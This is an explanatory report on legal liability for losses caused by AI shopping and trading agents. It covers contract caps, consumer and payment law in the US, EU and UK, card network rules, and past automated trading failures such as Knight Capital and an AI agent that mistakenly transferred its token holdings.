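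A higher liability cap is worth little if the exclusions stay the same. Suppose a manufacturer pays $60,000 a year for a pricing agent and negotiates a cap of three times its annual fees, or $180,000. The agent prices a product too low, and the manufacturer loses $150,000 in profit. The loss is below the cap, but if the contract excludes all lost profits, the manufacturer recovers nothing. It would have done better to negotiate a list of losses that count as direct, such as the shortfall on mispriced sales and the cost of unwanted goods.

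Some suppliers have made their standard terms more balanced. Linear (2026), a business software company, updated its terms in June so that the liability caps protect customers as well as the company. The caps don't apply to gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or fraud. They don't apply to indemnities either, so a customer could still owe a large sum if its own material led to a claim against Linear.

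OpenAI's business agreement includes a clause stating that the company is not the customer's agent, according to Loyal Agents. A human agent normally owes a duty of loyalty to the person or business they act for. The clause makes it harder for a business customer to argue that OpenAI took on that duty by supplying software that acts on the customer's behalf.

### When the terms fail

Consumers in the European Union have some of the strongest protection. Under a 1993 directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights at the consumer's expense. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes inappropriate limits on a consumer's rights when a business performs badly. If a liability cap fails this test, the rest of the contract normally still applies, so a consumer could keep the service and sue for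 more than the cap. They would still have to prove that the provider had broken a promise or a legal duty.

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies a similar test and bans some terms outright. A business cannot exclude liability for failing to provide a service with reasonable care and skill. It can limit that liability, but not to less than the price the consumer paid, and the limit must also be fair. A cap of twelve months' fees might meet the minimum and still fail the fairness test. British law also treats a compulsory arbitration clause as unfair to a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less.

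Providers seem to take account of the difference between consumers and businesses. In ConductAtlas's copy of OpenAI's terms for the EU, the usual liability cap of twelve months' fees or $100 appears in the part for business use.

A small firm has some protection, though less than a consumer. Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that relies on its own standard terms to limit liability must generally show that the limit is reasonable. Courts consider the parties' bargaining power and whether the customer could have bought the service elsewhere without the clause. If the limit is a sum of money, they also consider the supplier's resources and whether it could have insured itself. A large provider might struggle to justify a $240 limit. An American provider can often avoid this test by choosing American law in its terms, a choice courts usually respect in contracts between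 businesses.

IMDA cites Singapore's version of the 1977 Act as an example of a law that limits disclaimers. Some of the lawyers it convened asked when disclaimers should stop protecting companies from liability. If a company can escape responsibility for a bad outcome just by warning that it might happen, every company in the chain will issue the warning, and the user will bear the loss.

American courts can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable. They usually look for unfairness both in the term itself and in how the customer came to accept it, such as when the term was hidden or non-negotiable. This is a hard test for someone who has lost only money. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model for most states' sales law, presumes that a limit on consequential damages is unconscionable when a consumer product injures someone, but not when the loss is commercial. The code covers goods,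 and courts do not consistently apply it to software.

A customer has a better chance if the provider behaved very badly. New York courts, for example, will not let a company use a contract clause to escape liability for gross negligence, and New York law governs Public's agreement. Challenging the ban on class actions is usually harder. In *AT&T Mobility v Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule that treated many of these bans as unconscionable.

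The decision against Air Canada over its chatbot offers little guidance on any of this. The airline argued that its contract terms protected it, but lost on that point because it had not given the tribunal a copy of the relevant terms.

Contract terms also cannot take away the rights of people who never agreed to them. The person who lost a place in a fitness class to somebody else's agent is not subject to the provider's cap or its arbitration clause. By the same rule, as IMDA notes, strangers generally cannot enforce protections agreed between the user and the provider. They need a claim in tort, which the economic loss rule often blocks. If they do win against the provider, an indemnity may pass the cost back to the user.

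### Whether the user should bear the loss

Public tells customers that its limits on liability are essential and that it would not offer the service without them. Providers have good reasons for this position. The user chooses the task, decides how much money to put at risk and can check the agent's work, while the provider usually doesn't know the task or the amount at risk in advance. A firm buying $40 parts and a firm buying $40,000 machines may pay the same $240 a year. If the provider had to cover every loss, the first firm's fees would help pay for the second firm's losses.

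Losses can also be large compared with the fees. A single payment of $6,750 would use up the annual fees of 28 customers. If one customer in 20 had such a loss each year, full compensation would cost an average of $337.50 per customer, which is more than the annual fee, and the service could not continue at its current price. Customers who knew they would get their money back might also check orders less carefully.

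But if only one customer in 1,000 had such a loss, compensation would cost $6.75 per customer, or less than 3% of the fee. The strength of the providers' argument therefore depends heavily on how often their agents fail. A provider can learn this from its logs and from complaints across all its customers, whereas a single firm sees only the few mistakes its own agents make. The terms give the firm little help in estimating the risk. Robinhood, for example, warns that agents may "behave in unexpected ways" but doesn't say how often this happens or what it costs.

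Checking the agent's work is also harder than the terms assume. People use agents largely to avoid reviewing every order, and a provider that advertises this benefit is in a weak position to complain when customers skip the review. The lawyers IMDA convened thought developers should not exaggerate how reliable their agents are and then rely on broad disclaimers.

Providers have a strong case against unlimited liability, since only the user knows how much is at stake, but a much weaker one for capping it at twelve months' fees. The price of a $20 subscription is unrelated to how often the agent fails or how much a failure will cost. Competition might produce a better cap if some providers charged more and accepted more of the risk. For now, retail investors willing to pay extra for that protection have little choice, since all five brokers that Finder compared put the risk on the customer.

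## Getting money back through card, bank and consumer rules

A user who can't recover a loss from the agent's provider can still ask a bank or card issuer to reverse the payment. Banks routinely refund card fraud, usually without a lawsuit, but the refund rules mainly cover payments made without the customer's permission, and the user of an AI agent has usually given it permission to spend. An American whose agent overspends will probably have no legal right to a refund from the bank. European consumers are in much the same position with their banks, but they can often return what the agent bought.

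### How a chargeback works

A card payment involves the customer's bank (the issuer), a network such as Visa, the merchant's bank (the acquirer) and the merchant. If the customer reports an unauthorised payment, the issuer generally covers the refund at first. It can then use a chargeback under the network's rules to take the money back from the acquirer, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can defeat the chargeback with good enough evidence that the customer authorised the payment, according to *The Next AI Frontier*, an article by lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine.

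A merchant that loses a dispute may lose both the payment and the goods. If it loses too many disputes, its payment processor may penalise it or stop serving it.

Card networks allow chargebacks only for listed reasons, such as fraud, non-delivery or goods that don't match their description. Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a public dispute category for agents' mistakes, according to a newsletter from the software company TinyFish, so the customer has to claim either that they never authorised the payment or that something was wrong with the purchase. Neither claim fits well when an agent has simply ignored its instructions.

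### Debit cards and bank transfers: Regulation E

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards, prepaid cards and most electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, and limits what the consumer can lose through unauthorised transfers. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the limit is $50 if the consumer tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card or other means of access is lost or stolen, and up to $500 if they take longer. If they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, they can be liable for the full amount of any transfers made after those 60 days that an earlier report would have prevented.

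The bank has to prove that the consumer authorised a disputed transfer, but the definition of "unauthorised" is narrow. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition also excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access to the account (an "access device"). This exclusion lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

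The official commentary applies this to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, and makes the consumer "fully liable". If you lend your brother a debit card to buy $40 of groceries and he spends $400, the bank owes you nothing. If he had tricked you into handing over the card, the bank would have to treat the transfer as unauthorised.

If the same rule covers AI agents, a user who connects a debit card to a shopping agent bears the full loss when the agent overspends. Telling the provider to disconnect the agent may not end that liability, because the commentary requires notice to the bank. *Agentic AI Payments* (January 2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the American trade group for retail banks, calls this the "access device" trap.

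Regulation E also requires banks to correct certain errors, including an "incorrect" transfer, as the bank lawyer Lande points out in *New Reg E Liability* (2026). A user who had allowed an agent to spend only $400 could argue that its $900 payment was incorrect, but this argument looks weak because the bank sent exactly the amount the agent requested.

### Credit cards: Regulation Z

Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, the cardholder owes nothing if a stranger orders something online using only the card number and other details printed on the card, because the issuer has provided no way to check who placed the order.

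Use is unauthorised only if the person had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. This test is harder for the user to meet than Regulation E's, which mentions only actual authority, because a stored card may create apparent authority. Under the commentary, the cardholder is again liable when a person they trusted with the card spends more than the cardholder allowed.

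Credit cards, unlike debit cards, come with a separate right to dispute the goods or services themselves. A consumer who has tried and failed to settle a complaint with the merchant can raise most of their claims against the card issuer instead, and can withhold whatever they still owe for the purchase. The purchase must have cost more than $50 and taken place in the consumer's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law determines where an online purchase took place.

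This right helps only if the consumer has a good claim against the merchant. If the contract binds the user and the merchant supplied what the agent ordered, the user has no claim to raise against the issuer. Consumers can also dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, thinks this gives users more room to back out of an agent's purchase, but expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice.

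Businesses get less protection. Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not help the firm whose agent ordered 500 parts. Regulation Z's $50 cap does protect businesses, although a firm with ten or more employee cards can agree to give it up. Only consumers have the right to dispute goods. State law governs business transfers and all wire transfers. Goodwin explains that a payment generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it, when the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The bank would therefore probably refund none of the firm's $6,750 loss.

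### Whether software is a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent is not a person. This probably doesn't help the user, even though a rule about lending your card to a person would not cover lending it to software, because an unauthorised transfer must itself come from "a person other than the consumer". If the agent is only the user's tool, the user made the transfer. If the provider made it through the agent, the provider is a person, but probably one to whom the user gave access.

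The user's best answer may be that the provider obtained access by fraud, for instance by lying about what the agent would do. Lande raises this possibility for an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets. But the argument would rarely succeed, because an honest provider whose agent makes a mistake has not committed fraud.

Geoffrey Fowler, the reporter whose agent bought eggs, had a better case than most users because he had not authorised any purchase. The commentary's rule about exceeding authority applies to someone the consumer has allowed to make at least some transfers. A bank could still treat the eggs as a benefit to him, and the $31.43 he paid was too little for him to use Regulation Z's right to dispute goods.

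Goodwin considers it largely settled that users who hand over their credentials, to a human or an AI, are responsible for what follows. But Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, call it unresolved whether giving an agent access counts as authorisation under Regulation E. Goodwin's view seems right for a user who deliberately connected an agent that then overspent, because every reading of "person" leads to much the same result.

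When an attacker hijacks an agent with instructions planted on a web page, the user has a stronger argument that the payment was unauthorized with a credit card than with a debit card. For debit cards, Regulation E's commentary on fraud covers people who obtained the access device through fraud, so it may not apply to an attacker who never obtains the card. For credit cards, Regulation Z's commentary also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery".

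Regulators have not settled any of this. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), from a company that helps merchants fight chargebacks, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November. It also reports two September speeches. In one, Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, named liability among the unsolved problems of agent shopping. In the other, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said it was too early for new laws on AI agents but warned companies not to use agents to escape blame.

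### The $900 flight

Suppose a user in the United States tells an agent to spend at most $400 on a flight, and it books a non-refundable ticket for $900. The user should check the booking at once, because for reservations made directly with the airline at least a week before departure, federal rules generally require the airline either to hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or to let the customer cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. Assume the user notices too late.

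If the agent paid by **credit card**, the user probably owes the full $900. The agent had authority to buy a flight, and the airline is providing the flight it sold, so the user has no complaint to raise against the card issuer. Regulation E leads to the same result for a **debit card**, except that the money has already left the user's account.

An ordinary **bank transfer** from a consumer's account also falls under Regulation E, and the user again bears the $900. Transfers lack the card networks' chargeback process for complaints about a purchase, so the user has to persuade the airline to return the money.

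A **stablecoin** is a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The user sends the tokens directly, so no card issuer can reverse the payment. Klungness and colleagues note that Regulation E's protections have not been extended to payment systems built on cryptocurrency. In January 2025, as Payments Dive reported, the CFPB proposed to clarify how the regulation applies to newer kinds of digital payment, but it withdrew the proposal that May.

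The result changes if a thief steals the payment details and buys the $900 ticket for someone else. It also changes if the seller lied, for example if the user had allowed the agent to spend more than $400 on a refundable ticket and a travel website falsely described this one as refundable.

| Payment method | Agent ignores the $400 limit | Thief uses stolen details | Seller lies about refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
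| Credit card | User pays $900 | Issuer or merchant pays; user owes nothing for an online order made with the card details alone | Seller pays, if the user meets Regulation Z's conditions |
| Debit card | User pays $900 | Bank or merchant pays; user owes at most $50 after a prompt report | Seller pays, if the network's rules allow a chargeback |
| Bank transfer (not a wire) | User pays $900 | Bank pays; user owes at most $50 after a prompt report | User must recover the money from the seller |
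| Stablecoin | User pays $900 | User pays, unless someone recovers the tokens | User must recover the money from the seller |

The payment method matters a lot when there is a thief or a dishonest seller, but very little when the agent makes the mistake. The user still has a ticket. If they take the flight and would happily have paid $400 for it, they are $500 worse off, but having benefited from the flight further weakens any claim that the payment was unauthorised.

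### European and British payment law

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The UK has similar rules in its Payment Services Regulations 2017. If someone used a lost or stolen card, the customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK. A customer who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence may have to bear the whole loss. The bank cannot prove authorisation merely by showing that someone used the right card and password.

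These laws have no equivalent of Regulation E's express rule about a trusted person who spends more than they were allowed to. A payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way they had agreed with the bank. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, sees the core issue as when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave.

A user's chance of getting money back may depend on whether the bank knew about the spending limit. If the user set a €400 limit with the bank and the bank let a €900 payment through, the user can argue that they never consented in the agreed way. If the user told only the agent about the limit, the bank received what looked like valid consent to pay €900. The bank could also argue that a user who gave an agent their banking password was grossly negligent.

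European and British banks must also usually check online payments in two ways, for instance with a code sent to the customer's phone and a fingerprint. Suresh, who leads work on agents at the payment processor Worldpay, says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that these checks can stop an agent from completing a purchase. If the agent's €900 payment triggers a check and the user approves it without reading the amount, the user will struggle to claim that the payment was unauthorised.

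European and British payers also have a right that Regulation E does not provide. For up to eight weeks, they can reclaim an authorised payment made through the merchant if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the merchant charged more than they could reasonably have expected, as can happen with hotel and car-hire bills. This might help a user whose agent gave a merchant open-ended permission to charge a card, but probably not one whose agent approved an exact price, such as €900 for a ticket.

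In the UK, a credit card issuer also shares the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. That would help the customer of the dishonest travel website, but not someone whose agent bought an accurately described ticket.

In July the British government asked whether its rules on consent, authentication and liability still suit payments by AI agents, according to Lewis Silkin's *HM Treasury consults on a future proof framework for payments* (2026). The consultation closed in October, and Chargeflow found no government response by mid-November. The government also plans to bring some stablecoins issued in the UK under payments regulation, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom consultation on modernisation of payments regulation* (2026), so the stablecoin row of the table might eventually change for the UK.

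### The 14-day right to withdraw

Consumers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period runs from delivery. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, although the consumer may have to pay the return postage.

The European right to return online purchases is often the best remedy for an agent's mistake because nobody has to prove what the user authorised. If an agent told to spend €400 on a coat buys one for €900, the user can send it back and recover the €900. American federal law gives no general right like this for online purchases, so an American shopper depends mainly on the shop's own returns policy. The European right doesn't cover firms, so it would not help a company that received 500 parts because of an agent's mistake.

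The exceptions cover many of the things that people ask agents to book or buy:

- hotel rooms, car hire and event tickets for particular dates
- goods made to order, and food that spoils quickly
- sealed goods that are unsuitable for return for health or hygiene reasons once opened
- downloads that have begun with the consumer's express consent
- goods or services whose price depends on financial markets

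The right to withdraw also excludes passenger transport, so the user cannot rely on it to cancel the flight. But another EU consumer rule does cover transport. It requires the seller to make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay, usually by clicking a clearly labelled button. Otherwise, the order does not bind the consumer. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) treats it as unresolved whether an agent can give this acknowledgement for the consumer. If it cannot, the European user might escape the contract for the €900 flight, and so might every other consumer whose agent clicked the button alone. Courts may hesitate to release so many consumers from their contracts. The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would let consumers choose which purchases an agent must ask them to confirm.

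### What the card networks have promised

American card networks go further than the law requires by promising customers "zero liability" for unauthorised transactions. The promise does not cover a payment that counts as authorised, so it doesn't solve the problem of an agent that exceeds its instructions.

American Express has made the clearest commitment to pay for agents' mistakes. On 14 April 2026, American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, which will "protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error". The conditions are in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, which describes the protection as coming "in the future":

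- The customer must have an eligible US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must be registered with the company and use its software tools for agent purchases.
- The agent must send American Express a record of what the customer authenticated as their intended purchase, and the actual purchase must differ from it.
- The customer must first try to return the purchase, where that is possible.

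If the flight met these conditions, the user could recover the full $900, plus other reasonable charges the mistake caused. The $400 limit is easy to verify, but American Express may reject claims based on subjective requests. It gives "best" and "really nice" as examples, so a user who asked for "a good cheap flight" might get nothing. American Express can also change the terms at any time.

Chargeflow reports that the 24 October 2026 edition of Visa's rules makes cardholders responsible for any actions taken by an "Agentic Payment Provider", Visa's term for a company whose agents make payments. Before an agent can act, the provider must obtain the cardholder's consent and verify their identity. The agent may use only criteria the cardholder has set, and confirmation of each order must stay available for at least 120 days.

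These duties could help a user prove that the agent broke a $400 limit. But the edition adds no new dispute procedure, so the proof may be more useful against the provider than against the bank. Visa's rules also cannot take away a consumer's legal protection against genuine theft, because Regulations E and Z allow an agreement to reduce the consumer's liability but not to increase it.

Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were making live purchases from European merchants. Visa says its Agentic Ready programme lets banks test such payments with live cards and real merchants. Mastercard's Agent Pay programme registers agents and gives them substitute card numbers. Its rules require a clear record of what the user intended, secure payment details and an agent that others can verify. Chargeflow found nothing in these rules about who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

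In November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with all three networks for some American subscribers. Users approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. This should prevent many mistakes, but it also gives the bank strong evidence that the user authorised the payment.

### What banks, merchants and consumer groups want

Banks worry that customers will come to them first when an agent makes a mistake. The Consumer Bankers Association expects more disputes than current systems can handle, and says a bank may not be able to see what an outside company's agent did or why. In a January paper, it suggested that new legislation might be unnecessary and that the industry could write private rules binding developers, merchants and banks. *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking*, which the association published later, puts more weight on legal certainty and compares the present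 to 1978, when Congress passed the law behind Regulation E and gave people the confidence to use electronic payments. The Bank Policy Institute, another banking group, told Congress in June that lawmakers and regulators should consider what happens when an agent makes an unauthorised payment (*AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026).

Merchants fear that they will pay for mistakes they didn't make. Suresh expects some customers to falsely claim that an agent "went rogue", and warns that issuers tend to side with the cardholder when the merchant has no signed record of the instruction. She wants liability rules that don't unduly burden any party. American Express's promise protects its customers, but she notes that it doesn't settle what the merchant loses.

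The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America attended the discussions behind the bankers' January paper, which does not attribute views to individual participants. The National Consumer Law Center has long argued that Regulation E should protect people whom criminals trick into sending money, even though they technically authorised the payment. Similar reasoning would support refunds for users of hijacked agents. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, goes further in *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026). It warns that Regulation E, as written, would leave consumers unable to dispute an agent's purchases, whoever made the mistake, and asks the CFPB to update the regulation.

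Banks argue, fairly, that they cannot enforce a limit nobody told them about. Consumers can answer that they have no practical way to check how an agent will interpret their instructions. But if regulators simply gave users a right to a refund, chargebacks would often pass the cost to a merchant that had supplied exactly what the agent ordered. The agent's provider, which is better placed to fix the agent, might pay nothing. Goodwin expects large merchants to shift this risk to the provider by contract, but smaller merchants are less likely to have the bargaining power to do so.

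## Trading losses: past failures and who paid for them

An investor whose AI agent buys the wrong shares cannot return them, although a European shopper whose agent buys the wrong coat usually can. Exchanges cancel very few trades, and a mistake is not grounds for cancelling one unless the price was badly wrong. Automated trading systems lost large sums long before anyone connected an AI agent to a brokerage account, and regulators investigated the worst cases in detail.

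| Failure | Cause | How long it ran | Loss | What was cancelled | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US flash crash, May 2010 | Automated selling with no minimum price | About 20 minutes | No official total | More than 20,000 trades | Investors whose badly priced trades stood |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Software fault | 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Trades in six of 154 stocks | Knight and its shareholders |
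| Citigroup, May 2022 | Human error that controls failed to stop | 14 minutes | $48 million, plus fines | None in Stockholm | Citigroup, and investors who sold at the bottom |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | AI agent lost track of its own balance | One transfer | About $250,000 by the agent's account | Nothing | The agent's owner |

### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. Starting at 2:42 p.m., the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost another 573 points in five minutes and then regained 543 in about a minute and a half. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, told Congress that one stock worth more than $40 had traded for a penny (Schapiro, 2010, *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption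 on May 6, 2010*).

Orders with no price limit produced the strangest prices. Many investors had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell at the best available price once a share falls to a chosen level. Because some of the professional traders who normally buy in a falling market had withdrawn, that price was sometimes a "stub quote", a placeholder such as an offer to buy at one cent. Trading firms post stub quotes to meet a duty to quote prices and never expect anyone to accept them.

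Regulators later blamed the flash crash on a very large sale of stock-index futures on an already bad day, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A fund manager had used a program to sell contracts worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace tied to recent trading volume and with no minimum price. The program worked as its user had set it up, selling faster when panic pushed up trading volume.

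After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price before that period. If a share traded at $40 just before 2:40, the cut-off for a sale was $16. An investor whose stop-loss order sold at $15 got the shares back, but one who sold at $17 did not and was $23 a share worse off once the price recovered.

Later that year, officials estimated that more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders were triggered in the half-hour. If those orders were filled at an average of 10% below the closing price, the investors lost over $200 million to the buyers, nearly all of it on trades too close to the market price to cancel.

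### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012, its technicians installed new code on seven of the eight servers that routed its orders. One technician missed the eighth server and nobody checked, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

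Power Peg broke a customer's order into small pieces and sent them to exchanges until it had filled the whole order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares and never retested Power Peg. So when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server had no working count and kept sending orders. It made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 small customer orders.

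Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but staff did not usually read such messages. The account where the unexplained shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any system that could block orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

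By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, or roughly $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. Much of this loss was a transfer to the traders on the other side, who had sold to Knight at high prices or bought from it at low ones.

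The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, those whose prices had moved by 30% or more. Knight bore the losses on the other trades. A group of investors saved it from bankruptcy, Finextra reports, and it later merged with a rival, Getco. The investors provided $400 million in exchange for the right to roughly 70% of the company, so the existing shareholders paid for much of the loss. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty.

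### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Citigroup's loss in 2022 began with a typing error. On 2 May, a public holiday in the UK, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one box for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

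The trader checked the order. One field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price, which was $7,684.40. The data feed was down that morning, and the software used a price of −1 instead, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The field therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, showing 18 at a time, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down.

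Citigroup's "hard blocks", which a trader cannot override, stopped $248 billion of the order. Later checks stopped a little more, but orders worth $189 billion reached an algorithm designed to sell the shares gradually over the day. It had sold $1.4 billion by 09:10, when the trader noticed that a risk report looked wrong and cancelled the rest. Meanwhile, the employees covering for the usual monitoring team had been checking newswires to find out why share prices were moving.

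Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that the same block in London would have stopped the whole order.

The mistake cost Citigroup $48 million, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). The FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct in the UK, fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees firms' financial soundness, fined it £33.9 million. Together the fines were larger than the trading loss, but they went to the government, not to investors.

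Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8% in five minutes, according to Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*, and investors whose stop-loss orders sold at the bottom missed the recovery. Fortune (2022) reported that Nasdaq Stockholm nevertheless saw no need to reverse Citigroup's trades, because a market participant had caused the fall and the exchange's own systems had worked.

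An AI agent could make either firm's mistake. It can enter a value in the quantity field as easily as a trader can, and it can fail to track what it has already done, as Knight's server did.

### Lobstar Wilde's tip

Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent, lost track of its holdings. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent in February 2026, gave it a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000, and told it to make no mistakes. Strangers created a token named after it, $LOBSTAR, and put 5% of the supply in its wallet. The agent began regularly giving small amounts to people who asked.

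On 22 February, a user of the social network X asked for 4 SOL, a few hundred dollars' worth of another cryptocurrency, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives Pash's account of what followed. An earlier session had crashed before saving its memory, so the restarted agent had its personality files and long-term notes but no record that it already held some 52 million tokens. It bought a small amount to give away, checked its balance, mistook the whole 52 million for the new purchase and sent everything.

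Finder reports that the agent put the loss at about $250,000, while the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the tokens at $441,000. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once. The market price was therefore a poor guide to what the wallet could have raised in a quick sale. Pash had also paid nothing for most of the tokens, and trading fees soon raised the wallet's balance above $300,000.

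Nobody could reverse the transfer, because it was made on a blockchain, a shared record of who owns what that many computers keep in sync. Whoever holds a wallet's private key, a secret code, can sign a transfer from it, and once the network confirms the transfer, no bank, card issuer or exchange can undo it. The agent held the key, so its signature was valid, and only the recipient could have sent the tokens back.

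A court can order someone to return money sent to them by mistake. But Pash would first have had to identify the person behind an X account, and that person could then have argued that the tokens were a gift, since the agent was known for giving tokens away.

### When an exchange will cancel a trade

Share trades are easier to reverse than blockchain transfers because everyone who trades on an exchange accepts its rules in advance, including a rule on reversing "clearly erroneous" trades. Quoine, the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange, lost in court partly because its contract gave it no right to reverse such trades.

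The exchanges chose the 60% cut-off of May 2010 after the crash, so traders could not have known at the time which trades would be cancelled. They later adopted fixed thresholds. For an error in a single stock, the exchanges may cancel a trade if its price is beyond a threshold of 3% to 10% from a reference price, depending on the share price. For an error that affects 20 or more stocks, the threshold is 30%, which is why so few of Knight's trades qualified. Since 2013, price bands have also blocked most trades far from a stock's recent price and paused trading after a sharp move, so there are fewer trades at absurd prices to cancel.

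The thresholds are strict partly to protect traders on the other side. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $15 during a crash and sells them at $38 ten minutes later. If the exchange then cancels the purchase but not the sale, the trader has sold 1,000 shares they never owned and must buy replacements at the current market price. Traders who fear this may stop buying during a crash, which makes it worse.

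These rules do little to help with the most likely mistake by an AI agent, a normal trade that the user didn't want. Suppose a user asks for 100 shares at $50 and the agent buys 1,000. If the price has fallen to $45 by the time the user notices, the 900 extra shares have lost $4,500. The exchange will not cancel the trade, because $50 was the market price at the time. A broker also has to request the review, normally within 30 minutes, and a user who lets an agent trade unattended may not check the account until the evening.

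### Limits that brokers must set

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers that connect to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block mistaken orders and orders that would take the broker or any customer past a preset limit. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. When the SEC applied the rule to Knight, it found that the firm had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders going in, and no firm-wide limit that could stop the outgoing orders.

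The rule covers every order a broker sends to the market, including orders from customers' AI agents. But it exists to protect brokers and markets. A customer with $30,000 in cash can spend all of it on one mistaken order without exceeding any credit limit, and an order that size is far too small to look like an error in a heavily traded stock. A broker that breaks the rule pays its penalty to the government, so the customer needs a separate claim to recover anything.

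European law is similar. Under the EU's MiFID II directive, investment firms that trade by algorithm must set limits, test their systems and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The UK has its own versions of these rules, which Citigroup broke. The FCA defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as timing, price or quantity with little or no human intervention. That seems to describe an AI agent well, but the duties fall on regulated firms. A private investor who connects an agent to an account has no duty to test it, and it is less clear how much a broker must test an agent it doesn't own.

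### What SIPC covers

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a US non-profit, covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. As Finder explains, it does not cover a fall in the value of an investment or a claim about bad advice. American investors may still expect SIPC to help with such losses because brokers advertise their membership.

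If a broker collapses while holding $40,000 of a customer's shares and the shares are missing, SIPC should replace them. If the customer's agent turns the $40,000 into $25,000 through mistaken trades, SIPC pays nothing, because the account's holdings match the records. SIPC would not have helped Pash either, because he kept the tokens in his own wallet and not with a broker.

### Accounts opened to agents in 2026

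Most of the big retail brokers' agent services are less than a year old. According to Finder, Public launched its service on 31 March 2026, Robinhood on 27 May, Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi in late June. Their terms leave trading losses with the customer, but the US Securities Exchange Act voids any clause in which a customer gives up the protection of the Act or of the SEC's rules. A broker's legal duties therefore also depend on which of those rules apply.

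Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade or an investment strategy. If an outside agent chose the trade, a broker such as Robinhood can argue that it made no recommendation, so the duty never arose. This argument is fairly strong when the customer found and connected the model alone, but weaker when the broker built the agent or suggested strategies for it to follow.

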